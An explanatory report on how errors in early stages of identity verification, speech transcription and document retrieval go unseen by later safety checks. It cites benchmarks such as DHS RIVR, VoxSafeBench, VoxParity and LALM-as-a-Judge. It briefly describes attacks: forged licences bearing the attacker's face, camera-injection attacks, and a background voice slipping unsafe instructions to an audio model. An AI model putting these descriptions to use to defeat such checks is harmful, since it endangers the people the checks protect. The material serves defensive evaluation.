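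People still use the old detectors because they are free, fast and easy to install, and because tutorials still teach them. Cook and colleagues propose that libraries retire them where a better detector is about as easy to use. They acknowledge that neural networks have drawbacks, including that they need more computation and require training pictures that can raise copyright and privacy problems. They also note that buyers of biometric systems generally do not ask how well the face detector works.

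### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025 DHS tested commercial products for remote identity checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally at the Maryland Test Facility. The rally had separate tracks for matching, document validation and liveness. For each measure, DHS set a minimum standard, called a threshold, and a stricter goal. It published the results in 2026 under code names, though several companies have since said which product is theirs.

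The matching track compared selfies with the portraits on identity documents. It involved 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update reported in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* that 10 of the 16 systems met every threshold and 5 met every goal. The selfies caused little trouble, but some systems went wrong before the comparison, when cropping the face from the picture of the identity card. Biometric Update reported that many systems had also struggled with this step in an earlier round of DHS tests, commonly when the face was rotated.

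Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility and a co-author of the kiosk study, said high non-match rates might come from how the systems were configured or difficulty processing the images. If so, a fault in an early step showed up in the results as poor matching.

On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner as when the testers paired people at random. Biometric Update counted only seven systems with acceptable rates for similar pairs. A thief with several stolen licences would presumably use the one whose owner they most resemble, so the rate for random pairs understates how often the matcher would accept that thief.

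The liveness track used two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks, such as masks or printed photographs, that the check wrongly accepts as a living person. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine customers that it wrongly rejects as attacks. DHS tested 6 active and 12 passive systems. Three that did comparatively well were:

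| System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |

Identy's system stopped every attack but exceeded the 5 percent limit on rejecting genuine customers. Of the 12 passive systems, eight stayed within that limit, but only Paravision's met the threshold for stopping attacks. These figures come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

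A certificate may hide this tradeoff. Paravision, which competes in this market, notes that the widely used certification by the test laboratory iBeta requires an APCER of 0 percent but often allows a BPCER of up to 15 percent. A certified check could therefore turn away about one genuine customer in seven, and the public record would show only that the product passed.

Document validation had the worst results. The test used more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, a page from Microblink, one of the vendors. Six of the seven systems failed to meet the error threshold for accepting forgeries, for rejecting genuine documents, or for both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.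 One system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of forged ones.

The two strongest systems made different tradeoffs. Microblink's system accepted 0.88 percent of forged documents and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine ones. Incode's rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries. If 1 in 100 applicants had a forged document, then among 10,000 applicants Microblink's system would accept about 13 fewer forgeries than Incode's and reject about 250 more genuine documents. The better choice depends on how much a forgery costs the company and how easily a rejected customer can get help.

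### A forged document with a real face

Even when a system runs several checks, often only one of them can catch a particular fraud, because nothing is wrong with what the others examine.

| Attack | Document validation | Liveness check | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document with the attacker's own portrait | Should reject | Correctly passes | Correctly passes |
| Stolen document, attacker's own face | Correctly passes | Correctly passes | Should reject |
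| Stolen document, mask of its owner | Correctly passes | Should reject | May well pass |

An attacker may use a driving licence made with a false name and their own photograph. Because the attacker is alive and looks like the portrait, the liveness check and the matcher will let them through if both work correctly. These checks can stop the fraud only by mistake, just as they sometimes reject genuine customers.

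Suppose that document validation accepts 13.8 percent of forgeries, as Incode's system did in the rally. Suppose also that the matcher wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine pairs and the liveness check wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of living people. If these errors are independent, the share of such attackers who get through is:

0.138 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.136, or 13.6 percent

With a perfect matcher and a perfect liveness check, the share would rise to 13.8 percent. With document validation as good as Microblink's, it would fall to about 0.9 percent. The calculation does not describe any product on sale, because the rally's tracks tested different products separately. A combined product could also do worse than its parts, for instance if its capture program sent document validation a blurrier picture than the test did.

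The example leaves out a check that many services have. NIST requires agencies' identity services to compare the name, date of birth and other details with the records of the authority that issued the document, or with another reliable source. An invented identity would probably fail this comparison. But an attacker who prints a real person's stolen details next to the attacker's own portrait might pass it, since the details are correct.

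Face matching works better when the issuing authority shares its own photograph, which the NIST guidelines allow as an alternative to the portrait on the document. If the issuer's records hold the real owner's face, the same matcher has a chance to catch the forger, because the reference portrait no longer comes from the attacker. Some documents also contain data digitally signed by the issuer, which software can check mathematically instead of judging the document from a photograph.

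Attackers can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, inserting a forged picture or video into the connection between the phone's camera and the server that examines it. NIST warns that face matching does not prevent this and that liveness checks make it harder but do not always stop it. Its guidelines therefore also require services to look for signs that the picture did not come from a real camera. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that one compromised model can compromise an entire face recognition system.

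### Complete products on people's own phones

The limits and test results so far mostly concern single components. A service whose components all met the NIST limits could still reject many genuine customers. If document validation rejected 10 percent of genuine documents and the matcher rejected 1 percent of genuine pairs, together they would reject 10 to 11 percent of genuine customers, depending on how much their errors overlapped. That range doesn't include failed captures or liveness check errors.

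*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration, tested five complete commercial products. The 3,991 participants tried to verify themselves on their own phones, in whatever light they had. Any rejection of a genuine person counted as an error, whichever stage was responsible.

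The best of the five products rejected 10.5 percent of participants, three rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 percent, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. At least three of the five used face matching algorithms that NIST had tested, but a test of the algorithm doesn't cover the on-screen instructions, the capture, document validation or the liveness check.

Two of the products treated all the groups in the study about equally. One rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The product that rejected 53.1 percent performed poorly for nearly everyone. So the kiosk's pattern of failures does not appear in every product, even among those that make many errors.

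The study's figures may not apply directly to a real service. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a rejected applicant might, which probably makes the rejection rates too high. But the researchers also left out people who gave up partway through for technical or personal reasons, some of whom may have been unable to get the software to work. The study included no impostors, so it does not show whether the products that rejected more people were safer.

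The GSA study's main weakness for finding the cause of errors is that it reports only one combined error rate. If the best product rejects 10.5 percent of genuine customers, an engineer still doesn't know whether to improve the camera instructions, document validation or the matcher. GSA listed which step produces the most false rejections as a question for later analysis. The rally can show that a product's document validation is bad, but not how often a customer with poor lighting and an old phone would get through the whole process.

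### People the software cannot process

The consequences of a rejection depend on the fallback. In the kiosk study, Cook and colleagues explain that when the machine can't acquire a face, a person has to check the traveller's identity by hand, which they consider inconvenient and potentially prone to error. The manual check means a failed detection need not stop somebody from travelling. The published figures come from volunteers at a test site, so it is unknown how many real travellers System B had already sent to a manual check.

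By the study's estimates, people with the darkest skin would need the manual check about 18 times as often as otherwise similar people with the lightest skin. Each failure might delay a traveller by only a few minutes, but mostly the same people would be delayed on every journey. Asking people to remove hats and glasses would prevent some failures, but not those linked to skin colour or age.

NIST's guidelines allow a biometric check to perform at most 25 percent worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole, and their examples are of matching errors. If the same limit applied to failures to acquire, System B's overall rate of 7.05 percent would allow a rate of at most 8.8 percent in any group. Its rate in the darkest-skinned group was twice that limit. An evaluator who looked only at the matcher would miss this difference.

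The guidelines recommend that online services provide a trusted referee, a trained person who can make decisions about applicants the normal process cannot handle. The referee can help somebody who has no suitable document, whose name has recently changed, or who cannot take a clear photograph. Referees who compare faces or inspect documents must be trained to do so, and the service must reassess these skills every year.

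Such training matters for security as well as convenience. If human reviewers are easier to fool than the software, an attacker with a forged licence may have a better chance by deliberately submitting unreadable pictures so that a person reviews the case. NIST therefore requires the different routes through an identity check to give comparable assurance overall.

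## Speech transcription and what text-based checks miss

In many voice assistants, the safety checks run on a transcript. They can fail if the wake-word detector never starts the recording, the transcriber gets the words wrong, or the warning is only in the sound of the voice.

### The wake-word detector

A smart speaker analyses all the sound around it but normally sends a recording to its maker's servers only after it detects its wake word. The detector runs constantly on cheap hardware, so it has to be small. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues gained full access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it detects the wake word.

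The Echo's detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, the light comes on and the speaker starts uploading the recording. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the sound counts as a near miss, so the light stays off and the speaker uploads nothing. The threshold falls to 0.43 while the speaker plays music or handles a call. A mumbled "Alexa" that scored 0.5 would wake the speaker while it was playing music but not while it was idle.

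Once the upload starts, a larger program on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again and stops the upload if it doesn't find it. Apple, Google and Microsoft also used a second check. Because both programs have to detect the wake word, the second check reduces false activations but can't recover a wake word that the device missed. Xiaomi's speaker, by contrast, apparently uploaded near misses with its light off, so that the server could accept a wake word the device had rejected. That might catch some calls for help that would otherwise be missed, but it also sends private speech to a server without alerting the people in the room.

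Schönherr and colleagues focused mainly on false activations of smart speakers, because each one uploads part of a private conversation. They played television shows, news and other recordings to 11 speakers from 8 manufacturers, and also generated words that sound like wake words. Every speaker activated by accident, and the researchers published more than 1,000 verified triggers.

For a safety check further down the pipeline, misses matter more than false activations. Published figures for misses are much harder to find, partly because a missed wake word leaves no recording to examine. Manufacturers could measure misses by asking people with different voices and accents to say the wake word in noisy rooms.

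### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcriber is its word error rate (WER). A tester compares the transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the wrong words (*S*, for substitutions), the missing words (*D*, for deletions) and the added words (*I*, for insertions). If the speaker said *N* words:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. Suppose a patient leaves a 50-word message for a clinic that includes "I have not taken the tablets", and the transcriber writes "now" instead of "not". The WER is 2 percent, which would normally count as very good, but the clinic reads the opposite of what the patient said. If the transcriber had instead left out five "um"s, the WER would be 10 percent, but the clinic would have lost no useful information.

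Transcription errors can change what a system does. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested smart-home commands played against a background of other voices. The transcriber turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model then tried to deactivate the feet. That error is harmless because no such device exists. In another case, "Turn off the screen brightness" became "turn off this room privately", and the language model switched off privacy mode, which a user might not notice for weeks.

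An average WER can also hide differences between speakers. *VoxSafeBench* discarded every synthetic clip that the transcriber Whisper got more than 5 percent wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of the clips in African English and 6.8 percent of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent of those in various kinds of Chinese. The filter made sense for testing what models do with clear speech, but a working assistant also has to handle speech like that in the discarded clips.

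### Small error rates with large effects

In Korean, a single mistranscribed character can change the meaning of a question. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written questions into speech, added noise at several levels and transcribed the audio with Whisper. They then gave a language model each transcript and a passage containing the answer. In one example, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about the first dynasty's calendar.

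The researchers found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. One of their language models gave exactly the right answer on 53 percent of these, compared with 73 percent when it was given the original text of all 1,500 questions. The comparison is imperfect because questions that are hard to transcribe may also be hard to answer. About 88 percent of the wrong characters were in words that carry content, not grammatical particles.

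Larger language models did not make up for a bad transcript. Without added noise, transcription lowered every model's score by less than 2 percent. In the worst noise, which was ten times as powerful as the speech, the four models kept between 63 and 71 percent of the score they got with the true text. The two largest kept about 68 percent on average, and the two smallest about 67. Jung and Choi also told the models that the question came from a transcriber and might contain errors, but this didn't help, and one model did noticeably worse.

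In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how transcription affects a safety check. They started with 100 harmless conversations, had a language model rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe, and converted the results to speech. This produced 24,000 unsafe conversations of eight types and five levels of severity. Several language models then acted as judges, scoring each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

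The main measure, called sensitivity, is how much lower a judge's average score is for unsafe conversations than for harmless ones, at the severity level where that gap is smallest. It is a difference between two scores, not recall. The text-only judge, a Llama model, had a sensitivity of 0.457 when it read the true text. This fell to 0.282 when it read transcripts from a large version of Whisper, even though their word error rate (WER) on the unsafe turns was only 1.95 percent.

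Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that a safety judgement often depends on very few words, so a small error can remove the evidence. This is plausible but probably incomplete. A smaller version of Whisper made more errors on the same turns, with a WER of 5.27 percent, but the judge did slightly better with its transcripts, at 0.288. If wrong words were the whole explanation, the judge should have done worse. Something else about the transcripts, perhaps their punctuation, may have affected the scores.

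The error rates also differed by type of unsafe content:

| Type of content | WER, large Whisper | WER, small Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| General unsafe content | 3.05% | 7.58% |
| Self-harm | 2.83% | 7.25% |
| Dangerous activities | 1.80% | 4.82% |
| Deception | 1.80% | 5.13% |
| Violence | 1.55% | 4.13% |
| Hate | 1.53% | 4.06% |
| Sexual content | 1.53% | 4.81% |
| Harassment | 1.51% | 4.42% |

The transcriber made nearly twice as many errors on self-harm speech as on hate or violence, which is a problem for an assistant with a crisis classifier. All of this speech was synthetic, so the error rates for real people crying or whispering could be quite different.

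Judges that listened to the audio did not solve the problem. The best audio model in the main evaluation, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 0.280 when given both the audio and the true text, about the same as the text-only judge with faulty transcripts. That figure is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists 0.048 for the same model and the same kind of input.

### Words that nobody said

Some transcription systems output fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. The best-known study of this problem tested Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.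 One speaker had said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper's transcript added a "terror knife" and the claim that "he killed a number of people". The problem was more common for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

Whisper invents text because half of it is a language model, which predicts each word from the sound and the words before it. When the sound contains little information, the model predicts text that is likely in general. WER can't measure this problem in silent recordings because it divides by *N*, which is zero. Later researchers therefore count how often a transcriber outputs any text for audio without speech.

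Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran the same test on a later version, Whisper large-v3. The model wrote words for 61.9 percent of 42 silent clips, 97.0 percent of 600 music clips and 89.9 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures are 100 percent. Choices about what to count help explain why published rates for this version vary so much. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3 percent, while *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports 99.97 percent for recordings of city noise.

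The highest rates make the problem look more dangerous than it is. In the city recordings, Whisper transcribed 55.2 percent of the clips as "so", and only 8.5 percent of the inventions were longer than five tokens (words or parts of words). An invented "so" is unlikely to affect a safety check, although an invented sentence about a knife could well trigger one.

A developer who tests on edited recordings can easily miss the problem, because an assistant in somebody's kitchen receives unedited sound. Zolkepli searched several collections of recordings for invented text and for words the transcriber repeated over and over. He found them in 54.70 percent of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited sound from YouTube, but in only 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech. GigaSpeech also comes largely from YouTube, but its creators kept only the parts with speech.

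Newer transcribers invent text less often, but still do. On a set of noise recordings, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports invented-text rates of 25.2 percent for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and 4.5 percent for its own system. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem without retraining the transcriber. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, they adjusted the signals inside Whisper large-v3 while it ran, which cut its rate from 86.88 to 27.33 percent with little loss of accuracy on speech.

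A transcription model trained to output nothing when there is no speech may also output nothing when somebody speaks. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper that its developers had trained on sounds without speech. It wrote words for only 9.3 percent of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1 percent of the phrases that the audio contained, compared with 69.8 percent for the original Whisper. It also returned nothing for 58.0 percent of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, and somebody in trouble might well repeat a word such as "help".

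Zolkepli got better results by training on both non-speech sounds and recordings of people actually saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of real recordings without a voice. Many developers instead place a speech detector in front of the transcriber. This helps, but it adds another early stage that can discard a quiet speaker's words.

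### What a correct transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript normally omits who is speaking, how they sound and what else is audible. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduces VoxParity, a test of how much this matters when a voice agent has to act. Its 183 scenarios come from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and emergency calls. In almost all of them, the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background, so the agent should put the disconnection on hold. In another, a caller with a child's voice places a bet.

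Whisper's transcripts lost nearly all of this information. They left out 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone telling the caller what to say, and 11 of 13 background sounds.

Mangla compared 28 systems that take audio directly with a transcript cascade, meaning a system that turns speech into text and gives the language model only the text. Each system got credit for choosing the right action. To find out whether hearing the call made a difference, Mangla also gave 23 of the systems the exact words as text and calculated:

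Gain from hearing = (system's credit on audio − its credit on text) − (cascade's credit on audio − its credit on text)

Subtracting the cascade's difference removes effects that come only from transcription, such as a misheard number. A system passes if its gain is above zero by more than chance would explain. Only 11 of the 23 passed. Among seven live voice services that could take the test, only one passed. On calls with an audible cue, the median credit of all 28 systems was 0.34, the same as for the cascade, which works only from a transcript.

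The kind of error matters as well as the number. On calls where the sound required a protective step, an agent could dangerously carry out the spoken request instead. On ordinary calls, it could take a protective step for no reason.

| | Followed the words when it should have protected the caller | Took a needless protective step |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript cascade | 58% | 15% |
| All 28 audio systems | 41% | 12% |
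| Four leading audio systems | 34% | 18% |
| Human volunteers | 18% | 21% |

The comparison with people is rough because there were only about 20 volunteers, who were told that the caller's voice was what mattered. Another weakness is that nearly all the clips use one synthetic voice. For 247 of the 309 scored clips, only a program checked that the cue was audible, and it agreed with human listeners on just a third of the clips they both rated. In a separate listening test, people picked the intended cue 78 percent of the time, so some failures on tone may come from unclear recordings.

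### Cues that models identify but don't act on

Unclear recordings can't explain every failure. When Mangla asked the four leading systems in VoxParity what they could hear, all four identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' credit by 0.04, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would raise it by 0.28.

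*VoxSafeBench* separates three possible causes of such a failure. A model may not detect the cue, it may detect the cue but not act on it, or it may not know what to do even when it reads about the cue. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker was a child. They also repeated the request with the cue written out in words. For Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model in the test, the results on four cues were:

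| Cue | Identified it when asked | Responded safely to the audio | Responded safely to the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

When the speaker was a child, the model usually recognized the child's voice, and it usually responded safely when told in writing that the speaker was a child, but it responded safely to fewer than half of the recordings. Another model, Qwen3-Omni, identified the child in 90.0 percent of cases but responded safely in 0.5 percent. Stating a speaker's anger in writing helped much less, because the model often hadn't learned that it should calm the speaker down first. All the models had been told beforehand that the sound might matter, so they might do worse in ordinary use.

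These results suggest a simple way to improve systems that rely on text: describe the sound in the transcript. When Mangla gave the cascade's language model the exact words and a note about how the caller sounded, its credit rose to 0.76. No audio system scored above 0.57 without help. But the notes came from the instructions used to generate the audio, so they were always correct. With a real transcriber that labels emotions and background sounds, the gain was only about 0.06.

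Written rules also help. On calls with an emotional cue, the four leading systems beat the cascade by 0.33 when the scenario included a rule for responding to that cue, but had no measurable advantage without one. A developer can add such a rule without changing the model.

### What deployed products check

Published documents mostly describe checks on text, such as OpenAI's moderation of transcripts for GPT-4o. Mangla cites documentation from two speech-recognition companies, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, which offer to measure a caller's "sentiment". Both compute it from the transcript, so neither would detect distress that is only in the caller's voice.

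Products from companies other than these three may check the audio as well. Buyers can test this by playing a product the same sentence in a calm voice and in a frightened one, then comparing the responses.

Combining an audio model with a text-based check creates another gap, because the model may respond to something the transcript doesn't contain. *VoxSafeBench* includes recordings in which a second voice gives an unsafe instruction behind a harmless request. For every model, at least 46.8 percent of the unsafe replies to these recordings concerned instructions that the model had handled safely when it got them alone. A check on the transcript of the request might miss these instructions, since Whisper left out many second voices in Mangla's calls. A check on the model's reply would be more likely to catch the problem.

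### When transcription is the limit and when the language model is

When a system makes a wrong decision about speech, developers can find out which stage caused the error by giving the language model a correct transcript. If the model then decides correctly, the transcription caused the error, and if it still decides wrongly, the model itself is at fault.

Choi and colleagues did this with recordings from a smart-home product. Given the true text, the larger of their two cascades chose the right function and settings for 93.9 percent of the commands. That fell to 89.7 percent with clear recordings and to 44.8 percent when background voices were as loud as the speaker. With clear recordings, the language model's own errors lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and transcription errors by about 4, so improving either would help a little. With noisy recordings, transcription errors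 lowered it by 49 points, and a better language model would have made hardly any difference.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) provides the best evidence that the language model can be the limit. It compares Ultravox, which takes audio directly, with a cascade of Whisper and the same language model that Ultravox contains. Both systems sorted spoken news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. The transcript was correct in 81 percent of their shared errors, so a better transcriber could not have prevented those. In a typical case, both systems filed a story about a technology company under business.

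The 81 percent figure covers only errors that both systems made, so it leaves out cases where a bad transcript caused an error in the cascade but not in Ultravox. There were probably few of these, since the two systems gave the same answer for nearly all the stories. The bigger problem is that the figure depends on the task. When the same systems classified texts as positive or negative, 66 percent of their shared errors involved a faulty transcript. A story about football mentions football many times, so one wrong word rarely matters, but a lost "not" can reverse an opinion. Most safety checks are probably closer to classifying opinions than topics, at least when the danger depends on a few words.

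It is unclear whether developers should avoid the transcript altogether. In Billa's tests with background voices as loud as the speaker, the main Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, while the direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean, where a direct-audio model beat the cascade at every noise level. Choi and colleagues also found that direct audio usually did better in heavy noise, raising the 44.8 percent to 55.3. Jung and Choi worked on both of these studies, which used the same family of audio models. Billa didn't test that family, so the results may differ because of the particular models and not the two designs. Direct-audio models also make mistakes that a cascade avoids. One mistook a request for rap music for a request for rock, although Whisper had transcribed it correctly.

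If a warning is only in the sound, a transcript cascade will miss it, however good its transcriber and language model are. The developer has to give a later stage the audio or a description of it. Even then, results from VoxParity and *VoxSafeBench* suggest that the stage will often fail to act on the cue without instructions for handling it.

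## Document retrieval and checks that trust what was retrieved

Language models often answer questions using documents that a search program finds, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's manuals. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives only the few passages that the search returns, and many checks on its answer also use only those passages.

### From document collection to answer

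*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) describes a typical system, which answers medical questions from about 40,000 passages of research literature. A program first splits the text into chunks of up to 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 50 tokens, so a sentence at a boundary is less likely to be lost. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

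When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the search program ranks the chunks by how close their lists are to the question's. Some systems rank twice. In one version of Bal and Puhan's system, the search picks 30 chunks, and a slower model reads each one together with the question and reorders them. With or without the second ranking, their system keeps the top 10 chunks and drops the rest. Other systems also truncate the text to a fixed length. Finally, the language model gets the question, the 10 chunks and an instruction to answer only from them or reply that the evidence is insufficient.

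Retrieval can help a great deal when it finds the right passage. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small language models harmless factual questions. The models answered between 4 and 10 percent correctly from memory, and between 82 and 92 percent correctly when given a passage that contained the answer.

The usual measure of the search stage is recall at *k*, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the top *k* results:

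Recall at *k* = relevant passages in the top *k* / all relevant passages in the collection

If a collection has four relevant passages and three of them rank in the top 10, recall at 10 is 0.75. Raising the cutoff *k* can't lower recall, but it usually brings in more irrelevant text.

Real searches can miss most of what an answer needs. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge the top 16 passages retrieved for each of 200 medical questions. Only 21.8 percent of the passages were relevant, and 31 percent of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the passages covered 40.7 percent of the facts the experts considered essential.

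### A faithful answer without the warning

Suppose a user asks, "I take lithium. How much ibuprofen can I take for back pain?" Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels. A passage in the document collection warns of this, but it refers only to "NSAIDs", the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Ten passages about ibuprofen and back pain rank above it, and only those ten reach the language model.

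The model answers that adults can take 400 mg, up to three times a day, with food. A support check then splits the answer into claims and looks for each one in the 10 passages. Its score is usually called faithfulness:

Faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

The passages support all three claims, so the answer gets a perfect score of 1, although following it could poison the user.

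A better support check would not help. It receives the answer and the 10 passages, which would be the same if the collection contained no warning or if the two drugs were safe together. To tell these situations apart, the check would need information from outside the passages, which such checks normally exclude deliberately. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which presents one such check, describes this exclusion as intentional and acknowledges that the check may flag true statements when the passages are incomplete.

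The check can penalise the safer answer. If the model adds a warning about the danger based on its training, the retrieved documents support only three of its four claims, and faithfulness falls to 0.75. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, uses a nearly identical case, a warning that appears in none of the retrieved documents, as an example of what a faithfulness check should catch. Flagging such warnings is a sensible precaution because models do produce false medical claims, but the check can't distinguish a false warning from a true one.

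The effect on the whole system can be calculated. Suppose the search passes on the warning for 90 percent of the questions that need it, and the model then repeats it 98 percent of the time. For the other 10 percent of questions, suppose the model supplies the warning from memory 40 percent of the time. The share of users who get the warning is:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.922

If the support check deletes every unsupported claim, the share falls to 0.90 × 0.98, or 0.882. A language model can sometimes make up for a missing passage, which a face matcher can't do for a missing face, but a strict support check removes that advantage.

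Models may also leave out facts they could have given from memory, even when no check makes them do so. Kim and colleagues compared the same models with and without retrieval. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B stated the fact 39.4 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent from memory alone. For GPT-4o the drop was smaller, from 58.1 to 56.4 percent. When the search found the evidence and the model cited it, both models did better with retrieval than without.

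Average faithfulness scores reveal little about the search. Bal and Puhan used a language model to rate whether the passages contained everything needed (recall) and whether they supported the answer (faithfulness):

| Search method | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| Embedding search with a second ranking | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| Search that favours varied passages | 0.775 | 0.893 |
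| No passages at all | 0.000 | 0.978 |

The system scored highest with no passages, because the answers then had nothing to contradict. Other scoring software is too strict. In a small test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the widely used program RAGAS gave all 20 answers less than the full score of 1, including five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counts even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim.

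Even a check that has the full source may miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language-model judges that compare a doctor's note with the complete transcript of the consultation. Each test paired a correct note with a flawed copy. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent, where 50 is chance.

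Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the correct ones. Recall was still low, but the method could suit drug questions, where a pharmacist can write the list of required warnings in advance.

### An audit that noticed and an escalation that didn't help

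A later stage can sometimes detect that its evidence is damaged. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, prepared four versions of each of 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies: one clean, one compressed so that details disappeared, one missing required items, and one containing noise and contradictions. For each version, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision, audited the evidence and the decision, and then ran an escalation stage meant to rescue troubled cases, for a total of 720 calls.

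An output counted as well formed if software could read it and found all the required fields. The shares of well-formed outputs were:

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Items missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

An engineer who checked only whether outputs followed the required format would have thought that damaging the evidence improved the system. The increases for missing items were small enough to be chance. The other increases may have occurred because the model had less to fit into the format, but Rahman did not test this. Format compliance with undamaged evidence was also so low that a system with more reliable formatting might not show the same pattern.

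The audit stage reported a problem in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on damaged evidence, although six also carried a marker of false assurance. The escalation stage recovered none of its 112 well-formed cases. Rahman points out that recognising a problem doesn't supply the missing evidence. The experiment did not include an escalation stage that could search again or hand the case to a person.

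These results are based on fields that the model filled in about its own work and that no human checked. A stage counted as successful only if the model judged validity positively, so a model that correctly called the evidence inadequate would apparently have counted as failing. The zero recovery rate may therefore make the pipeline look worse than it was.

The perfect detection rate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary retrieval either. A case file that lacks a required item has a visible gap, but a list of 10 retrieved passages looks complete even when a relevant passage is missing. The faulty search index that went unnoticed for eleven days also returned documents that passed every automatic check.

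### Abstaining, removing passages and supplying fixed rules

Models don't reliably decline to answer on their own when their evidence is thin. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question when given no passages, but only 18.6 percent of questions when given some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. Many of the passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, and the models often answered wrongly anyway.

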